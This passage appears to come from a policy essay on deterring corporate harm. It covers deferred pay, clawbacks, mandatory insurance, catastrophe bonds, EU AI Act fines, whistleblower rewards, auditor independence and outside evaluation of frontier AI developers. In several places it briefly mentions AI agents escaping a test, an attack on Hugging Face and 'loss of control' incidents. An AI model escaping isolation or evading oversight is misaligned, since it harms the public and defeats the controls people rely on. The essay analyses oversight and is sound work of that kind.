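The two arguments differ mainly in whether they assume the firm profits from the offence. Leniency makes sense for a company whose employees act against its interests, but is dangerous for one like DuPont. Prosecutors may not know which kind of company they are dealing with. They could avoid the problem by doubling the fine for firms without a compliance team instead of halving it for firms with one. A firm without a team would then expect to pay $2 million, so it would still have a reason to set one up, and misconduct would not become cheaper. CLS Blue Sky Blog recommends compulsory monitoring and audited reports for the same reason.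 American power plants, for example, must report key pollutants every hour and face penalties if they don't. Compulsory monitoring still requires someone to check that it is real.

The model leaves out the value of what other people learn from a confession. When an AI company reports that its agents escaped from a test, other developers can look for the same weakness in their own systems. That may justify rewarding prompt reports of accidents, even when the misconduct is over. A separate fine for late reporting would encourage disclosure without reducing the penalty for the original carelessness.

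### Making executives wait for their pay

An executive who sells her shares before her firm is penalized has little reason to prevent the penalty. Deferred pay addresses this by making her wait several years to collect.

In the earlier example, a $15 million compliance programme saved the firm $25 million over its life, but only $11 million in the six years before the chief executive sold her shares. If she had to keep them for five years after leaving, she would count eleven years of savings, worth nearly $17 million, and would want the programme. Having to hold them for just over nine years in total would be enough. But DuPont paid its largest settlement 33 years after deciding to keep polluting, and hardly anyone would take a job if they had to wait that long to be paid.

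A clawback lets a company take back pay that an executive has already received. Recovering only the gain from misconduct is too weak a deterrent when the executive may not be caught. The executive who made $4 million by selling overpriced shares had a one-in-three chance of exposure, so if the company could recover only the $4 million, she would still expect to gain $2.7 million. If it could recover the whole $24 million she received for the shares, she would expect to lose $4 million. The company must also be willing to pursue a former colleague, who may have spent the money.

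A 2022 SEC rule makes companies listed in the United States recover bonuses that executives earned on accounts the company later had to correct. It also forbids companies to reimburse executives for the loss, which blocks an easy way around the penalty in the model above. An accident with an AI model would not trigger this rule unless the accounts were also wrong. To cover accidents, a board would have to define them in executives' contracts, perhaps as the release of a model that had failed a required test.

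Evidence from executives' behaviour suggests that deferring pay deters those who plan to leave before the trouble starts, but not those who expect no trouble. Workplace violations fell after the 2005 accounting rule led many firms to grant fewer stock options, so changing pay can change conduct. But this changed the kind of pay executives received, not when they received it. In Amiram and colleagues' sample, executives accused of misreporting lost an average of $18 million on shares they had kept. A rule requiring them to keep those shares would hardly have changed their incentives, since they had already chosen to keep them.

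Deferred shares also align an executive's interests only with those of long-term shareholders, so she will profit when they profit from harming other people. Pfleiderer has proposed adding a director to the boards of repeat offenders whose pay rises when the company avoids fines but not when profits rise. This director would have a strong reason to stop misconduct, but he would lose money if he exposed an offence that the authorities had missed, so his pay should not depend on fines alone.

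### Insurance that the developer has to buy

Pay rules do little about losses that exceed the company's value. Judgment-proof owners ignore the part of the harm they could never pay for, and compulsory insurance makes them pay for it in advance through premiums.

How well insurance corrects a firm's incentives depends on how well the insurer can judge the danger. Full cover for the $1 billion accident would cost the earlier firm all of its $100 million in assets, so it would have to abandon the project or make it safer. If the insurer can verify that the $15 million safeguard works, it stops charging for the risk, and the firm installs the safeguard and earns $5 million. If the insurer can't verify this, cover still costs $100 million, and the firm gives up a project that could have been worthwhile.

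An insured firm also has less to lose from an accident, which economists call moral hazard. Trout reviewed the evidence on whether insurers' inspections and conditions outweigh this effect. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution has sometimes made firms less careful, but insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made them more careful. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power plants and charges each plant according to what the inspectors find.

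Trout expects little from a rule that makes every AI business carry a policy of about $100 million. Insurers would exclude catastrophes, and the largest companies would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent. He prefers a rule that requires the few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes and bans captives. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell that much, so he wants the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and the government to threaten them with a compulsory pool of insurers if they don't. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, and every member would benefit from the safety research it paid for.

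The developers would pay the premiums. Trout reports that insurers might charge more than 10% of the amount insured for such a new risk, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical insurance against cyberattacks. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. Gulf News reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, so the annual premium would equal little more than one day's revenue.

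But Anthropic could pay $2 billion in damages itself, so a policy of that size does little to solve the judgment-proof problem. It would cover 1.6% of the cost of a disaster as expensive as Hurricane Katrina. Any improvement in safety would have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions, which it could enforce by threatening to refuse cover.

Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes. A fair annual premium for a $2 billion loss is $20 million if the yearly chance is 1 in 100, but $200,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. An insurer that can't distinguish these cases can't charge the safer company less. According to The Next Web, Anthropic told investors in its filing that a disaster caused by AI might be too large for any one insurer to cover.

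Trout replies that insurers have priced rare dangers well when they knew what to look for, as with nuclear accidents. They did badly with dangers they had not thought of, such as the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the losses of businesses closed during the Covid pandemic. He adds that insurers who can't price a company's technology can still refuse to cover a company that skips basic precautions, or charge it more as its business grows. Charging by size would slow companies down but would not make them more careful. Trout works for an AI insurer, so he has a financial interest in the idea, but he concedes that the pricing problem is serious.

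### Rivals, bondholders and courts

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes shared residual liability. If a frontier AI company could not pay for all the damage it caused, the other frontier companies would pay the rest. Friedman models this on the associations in American states that pay customers of failed insurance companies. A formula would set each company's share according to its risk, and might use its computing power and AI revenue. The companies would have reason to watch one another and share safety techniques, because they could lose money from a rival's disaster.

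The company that causes the disaster pays no more than before, because it still can't lose more than it owns. The scheme makes that company more careful only if its rivals can put pressure on it, and each rival may leave this to the others. Suppose four rivals would share the bill equally, and $100 million of monitoring would reduce the expected bill by $200 million. A rival that paid for the monitoring alone would spend $100 million to reduce its own expected share by $50 million, so none would do it without an agreement. A formula based on computing power and revenue also does little to reward a company for being careful, because the company can reduce its share only by shrinking.

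AI companies may also not have enough money to compensate victims. Anthropic (at its first close), OpenAI ($1.25 trillion) and SpaceX, which owns xAI (about $1.95 trillion), were together worth just under $5 trillion. Including Google and Meta would raise the total, but a catastrophe that cost $16 trillion would probably wipe out much of the industry's value when victims needed compensation.

Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests that AI developers copy the bonds insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them a high return every year. If a defined disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose their money. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount to attract investors,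 so the developer would pay 10% to 14% of the amount covered each year. If five developers paid $10 million each, the fund could hold between $350 million and $500 million.

An independent safety index would set each developer's exact payment, but the difference between developers' payments could be too small to matter. On $100 million of cover, a developer that paid 14% instead of 10% would pay an extra $4 million a year, about half an hour of Anthropic's revenue. Even the largest fund in this range would cover only 0.4% of the cost of a disaster like Katrina. AI Frontiers suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which would still be at most 4% of that cost.

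It is also hard to define the event that triggers payment. If the trigger is a court judgment, victims may wait for years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a set amount of computing power, could allow quick payment but might miss a disaster of another kind. If the trigger is the industry's total losses, one careless company can spread the cost of its carelessness over the rest. Investors would also demand a higher return on a bond that lost them money just as their technology shares collapsed. Still, the price would be useful, because if nobody bought the bonds at 14%, that would suggest investors thought the danger was greater than 2% a year or did not trust the estimate.

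Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes using punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. His idea is to charge for an uninsurable catastrophe before it happens, through smaller accidents that the company can pay for. Suppose careless testing creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $16 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $1.6 billion. The same carelessness has a 5% chance of causing a minor accident first. A court that dealt with the minor accident could add

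$1.6bn ÷ 5% = $32bn

to the damages. A careless developer would then face an expected cost equal to the harm it risked, even though nobody could collect $16 trillion afterwards.

If courts award punitive damages for small accidents that are warning signs of large ones, the developer pays while it still has money and has a reason to prevent such accidents. But the court has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If that chance were 1 in 100,000, the right sum would be $3.2 billion. The US Supreme Court has also said, in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so a $100 million accident would usually support less than $1 billion in punitive damages. Large awards for small accidents would give companies a reason to hide them, and some catastrophes might come without a smaller accident first.

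### The largest European fine

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Anthropic was one of these in 2024, when its revenue was $386 million, but its revenue rose to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026).

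A fine in 2027 would depend on revenue in 2026. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). If revenue in the last quarter only matches the $81 billion annual rate the company reported for the end of October, the year's total will be about $53 billion.

| Year of the fine | Revenue that counts | Largest fine | Share of a $1.75tn valuation |
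|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $4.59bn | $138m | 0.008% |
| 2027 | about $53bn | about $1.6bn | 0.09% |

The fine for 2026 is less than a day of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. It is based on the previous year's turnover, which is far below current revenue because the company is growing so fast. A fine based on profit could have been even smaller, since Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

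These small percentages don't show whether the fines deter, because a valuation reflects everything investors expect a company to earn, while a firm deciding whether to break a rule compares the fine with its gain from that breach. If leaving out a required safety document saves $1 million, a $138 million fine deters if the chance of paying it is above 0.7%. If a company skips a required test to release a model two months early, and the model brings in $10 billion a year at a profit margin of 25%, the breach is worth about $420 million. A $138 million fine wouldn't deter that breach even if the company were certain to pay it, but a $1.6 billion fine would if the chance of paying it were above 26%.

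The valuation matters when the breach affects the share price. If an early release raised Anthropic's value by 1%, its shareholders would gain $17.5 billion on paper, eleven times the largest fine for 2027. Those who then sold would keep the gain even if the Commission later imposed the full fine. But a company that broke the rules might also lose European customers or have to withdraw a model, and either could cost it more than the fine.

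A fine may deter a firm and still not match the expected harm. If skipping the test creates a 1% chance of a disaster that does $125 billion of harm, the expected harm is $1.25 billion. The largest fine for 2026 covers about a ninth of that. The largest fine for 2027 covers all of it only if the firm has at least a 78% chance of having to pay.

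## Inspection, whistleblowing and the power to stop

A fine deters a firm only if the firm thinks it might be caught, and Shapira and Zingales point out that a larger fine gives the firm more reason to hide the evidence. Suppose a firm has a 30% chance of being caught and could cut that to 10% by spending $5 million on secrecy. If the fine is $20 million, secrecy saves the firm an expected $4 million, which is less than it costs. If the fine is $50 million, secrecy saves an expected $10 million, so it is worth paying for. The larger fine still deters more, because misconduct now costs the firm an average of $10 million, including the secrecy, instead of $6 million. But if the firm offends anyway, the public is only a third as likely to find out.

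Fines also work badly on people who don't see the danger. The chemical plant's shareholders gain $9 million by skipping the upgrade, so a 10% chance of losing more than $90 million would deter them. If the executive acting for them thinks the chance is 1%, the loss has to exceed $900 million to deter the executive. Nobody does the calculation if everyone at the plant has come to regard the missing upgrade as normal.

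A fine can't bring back the dead or remove a chemical from the sea. Shapira and Zingales would therefore make companies prove that persistent chemicals are safe before using them, while presuming that chemicals that break down are safe until proven harmful. A government can lift a mistaken ban, but nobody can recall a chemical that is already in the groundwater. They concede that Europe's stricter approach has not yet controlled persistent chemicals well. Regulators there still need a lot of evidence to classify a chemical as persistent, and industry lobbies against restrictions.

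### Who exposes fraud

Acting early requires information, and the people who have it mostly work for the firm. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, and journalists and regulators from outside the financial markets exposed 13% each. Auditors exposed 10%, the SEC 7% and shareholders 3%. An employee may come across a fraud during ordinary work, without having to go looking for it as an outsider would.

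More employees seem to report fraud when they can be paid for it. Under the American False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. This matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there and 14% in other industries. The difference remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for several features of the industries, although health-care fraud may also be easier for ordinary staff to notice. Congress gave whistleblowers legal protection in 2002 but no rewards, and they found no sign that this protection had an effect.

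Most whistleblowers need a strong reason to come forward. Of the employees who blew the whistle under their own names, 82% said they had been dismissed, pushed into resigning or stripped of responsibilities. Employees who kept quiet may have expected even worse treatment.

Suppose an engineer thinks that reporting her employer has an 80% chance of costing her $2 million in earnings. If her report has a 10% chance of leading to a fine, and she would receive 15% of it, the reward covers her expected loss only if the fine is at least

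$1.6m ÷ (10% × 15%) ≈ $107m

Shapira and Zingales want to extend such rewards and private lawsuits to pollution. They suspect that someone at DuPont would have come forward for tens of millions of dollars. One employee later explained his silence by saying, "I wasn't about to go against the paycheck that supported my family." But a 15% share of the $16.5 million DuPont paid the EPA is only about $2.5 million, so the scheme needs large penalties as well as a promise to share them.

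Early exposure also makes the firm pay sooner. Shapira and Zingales calculate that if DuPont had paid ten years earlier, a 7.4% chance of being caught, rather than 19%, would have been enough to justify the incinerator.

One proposal is to let insiders sue directly where the regulator is likely to be under the industry's influence, and otherwise leave cases to the regulator. Rewards for whistleblowers may attract weak claims, and an employee whose reward grows with the fine has a reason to wait while the harm gets worse. Paying only the first person to report would make waiting riskier.

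Internal reporting works best when the problem loses the company money, as theft does. When the company profits from the problem, managers may already know about it, and an employee has to tell someone outside the company.

### Directors who would rather not know

The internal documents that Shapira and Zingales read did not show DuPont's directors or chief executives taking an active part in decisions about PFOA. After questioning one chief executive, the neighbours' lawyer concluded that the executive had apparently not known how harmful PFOA was. Directors have a reason not to ask about such risks, because they are hard to blame for what they don't know.

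Delaware law requires directors to set up a system that brings them bad news and to respond to its warnings. Until recently, judges dismissed almost every lawsuit over this duty. They have since given shareholders more access to internal documents, including 44,000 about air safety at Boeing after the 737 Max crashes. They have also treated missing records about a risk central to the business as evidence against the directors. Shapira and Zingales expect these changes to make boards ask for written reports on safety, which would force employees to record problems. But in 2025 Delaware's legislature restricted shareholders' access to documents again.

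Shareholders bring these lawsuits, and any damages go to the company. If pollution is profitable and nobody has found out, shareholders have no reason to sue. The duty is therefore more useful against risks that would also hurt them.

Shapira and Zingales propose a levy on secret settlements to discourage companies from buying victims' silence. The levy would be reduced or waived where victims have good reasons for privacy. Some scholars defend secrecy because a victim can charge the firm for it, which raises the cost of misconduct. Shapira and Zingales reply that a victim who doesn't know how many others there are can't tell what her silence is worth. Publicity might also have warned people harmed by other companies using the same chemical.

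The levy would have to be high to end secret settlements. Suppose a victim's claim is worth $10 million, and publicity would bring the firm another $50 million of claims. The firm would then pay up to $60 million to settle secretly. With a 50% levy, a secret settlement of $30 million would cost it $45 million, so it would still save $15 million.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a firm for work may lose that work by telling the truth. Suppose a client pays an auditor $1 million a year and would normally stay for five years. Honestly reporting a violation has a 50% chance of losing the client, an expected cost of $2.5 million. A false report has a 5% chance of costing the auditor a licence worth $20 million, an expected cost of only $1 million. Random checks that raised the chance of exposure to 20% would increase the expected cost of lying to $4 million, making honesty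 cheaper. Having the regulator choose the auditor would also make honesty cheaper, because the client could no longer switch auditors.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested such changes in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution every year. Auditors caught cheating could lose their certification, and none could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, the usual price of an audit was lower than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that auditors often didn't take them all. They falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit in 29% of cases.

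The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half:

- The researchers and the regulator assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee high enough to cover the work.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants also cut their pollution, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups and reported more honestly on those in the reformed group, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

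The experiment made all four changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The auditors were also measuring something that a second engineer could measure within a few weeks, and the regulator often punished plants when it had good evidence. An honest auditor will achieve less where people don't agree on what to measure or where nobody acts on the result.

### AI oversight in December 2026

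Most outside inspection of frontier AI companies depends on their consent.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspector | What the inspector may see | Who learns the results | Who can halt work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's law | No outside inspection required | – | The public sees safety plans, and the state receives incident reports | The company |
| New York's law, from January 2027 | No outside inspection required | – | As in California | The company |
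| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The model, including its source code | The Commission | The Commission, for models on the European market |
| White House accord | The company | What the company agrees to | Whoever the company agrees to tell | The company |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what an employee sees | The public, after redactions | Anthropic |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | An agreed selection | Mostly the public, after redactions | OpenAI |

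California's law makes large developers publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's law gives them 72 hours to report. These rules give the state information sooner, but a company can report only what it has noticed. California also protects employees who manage serious risks if they warn the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not protect warnings to private evaluators, and it offers no reward. Since its largest fine is $1 million per violation, a whistleblower given 15% of the fine would receive at most $150,000 per violation.

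Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. If developers can pick their auditors and negotiate their fees, Gujarat's experience is a reason to add random checks by someone other than the auditor.

The EU's powers are the strongest in the table. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from companies and test general-purpose models, either itself or through independent experts. It can also demand that a company reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine a company that refuses. But these are powers over products, and they don't clearly cover training runs or unreleased models. This limit matters because the July attack on Hugging Face began during a test.

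The White House accord has no legal force, so a company that broke its promises would face criticism but no fine. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its conclusions. The team has six members, and Anthropic can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models.

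Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture is closer to Gujarat's old system. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that inspectors should have no other significant business with the companies they inspect. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it could still lose Anthropic's business.

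In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is much narrower than an employee's. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), they can't read internal Slack messages, and OpenAI must be told before Apollo has a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams. Mother Jones'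 publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' own terms support much of the magazine's criticism.

Apollo's terms also contain useful protections. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited their work. Mowshowitz quotes further conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers will at least know that something is missing.

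Employees also need to feel safe talking to the assessors. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account is right, the dismissals may discourage their former colleagues from speaking freely.

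### Cost, secrecy, expertise and capture

Inspection costs money even when it finds nothing. Suppose an engineer charges $3 million to check a chemical plant, and one plant in ten lacks the upgrade. Checking ten plants costs $30 million and finds one missing upgrade, which is worth $20 million to society. If the engineer instead visits a random fifth of the plants, and the state fines any plant he finds without the upgrade $50 million, skipping the upgrade costs shareholders an expected $10 million and gains them $9 million. Every plant that could pay the fine then has reason to install the upgrade, and inspection costs an average of $600,000 a plant. Frontier developers are few and rich, so the evaluators' wages matter less than the staff time and delay.

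Companies have a better argument for secrecy, which is that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes this fear. According to its unnamed sources, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications in early October. Anthropic said this was not true of all its talks. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

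Some company secrets are commercially valuable and also dangerous to publish. METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Anthropic removed much of the supporting detail from the report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that explaining the speed-up would show others how to go faster. Anthropic could instead give the full report to a public authority bound to keep it confidential, and let METR tell the public how the redactions affect its conclusions.

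Inspectors may also lack the knowledge to judge what they see. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that test results are hard to apply outside the test setting. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or missed key details, according to one of them. A regulator with fewer specialists would probably do worse, although it can hire experts, as the Commission is allowed to do.

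Inspectors need less expertise to answer some important questions. An inspector who can't predict what a company's AI agents would do if they escaped can still check whether the company isolated them as its own rules required. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments at OpenAI covers whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

A regulator or evaluator may also come to serve the companies it inspects, because evaluators need access from the companies and their staff may hope for jobs there. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before making it an assessor, and that Goodfire declined. To reduce this risk, someone other than the company could assign evaluators at random, and several bodies could inspect independently, so that a company would have to win over all of them. Closeness to an industry can also help regulators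 find fraud. In the fraud cases, regulators outside the financial markets exposed nearly twice as many frauds as the SEC, partly because they learned about the companies through their ordinary work.

### Stopping before the harm

METR's report on Anthropic's speed informed the public, but METR had no power to slow the company down. California sued OpenAI the same month. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit may bring out internal documents, as one did at DuPont, but this one began four months after the attack.

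Anyone with the power to halt work will sometimes stop something harmless. Suppose a regulator delays 100 model releases by a month each, and one of those delays prevents a disaster costing $125 billion. If each model would bring in $10 billion a year, and revenue is a fair measure of what society loses by waiting, the delays cost $83 billion in total and are worthwhile. If customers also lose benefits worth the same amount, the total rises to $167 billion, which is more than the disaster would have cost. The regulator therefore needs good evidence before ordering a long halt, but a short one can be worthwhile on weaker evidence if the company uses the time to learn more about the risk.

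The person who decides whether to stop a project should not gain from either answer. A company that can overrule its evaluator will weigh the delay against its own losses, while an official who fears blame for a disaster may stop too many projects. A short emergency halt that lapses unless a court or an independent panel renews it would limit both errors. The halt would also have to cover training and internal testing, because an AI agent can do harm before anyone sells it.

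### Pressures that inspection leaves in place

Even perfect inspection would not change the owners' limited liability, the investors' taste for extreme outcomes or the share price. If the rules allow a risk, an inspector who measures it accurately will still report that the company complied. A company that knows the danger and profits from it needs a legal limit on the risk or a higher price for taking it.

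Inspection can only partly address the pressure of competition. Inspecting one company does not slow its rivals, and halting only that company may let them get ahead. Inspectors at all the companies could check whether each was keeping a joint agreement to slow down, but the companies or their governments would first have to reach that agreement.

Inspectors can also come to share a company's idea of what is normal. A team that works in the same office for years may accept each new exception along with the staff, while a newcomer is more likely to notice a warning sign. Gujarat's auditors became more honest when their rewards changed, but better rewards would not help an inspector who sincerely regards the warning sign as routine.
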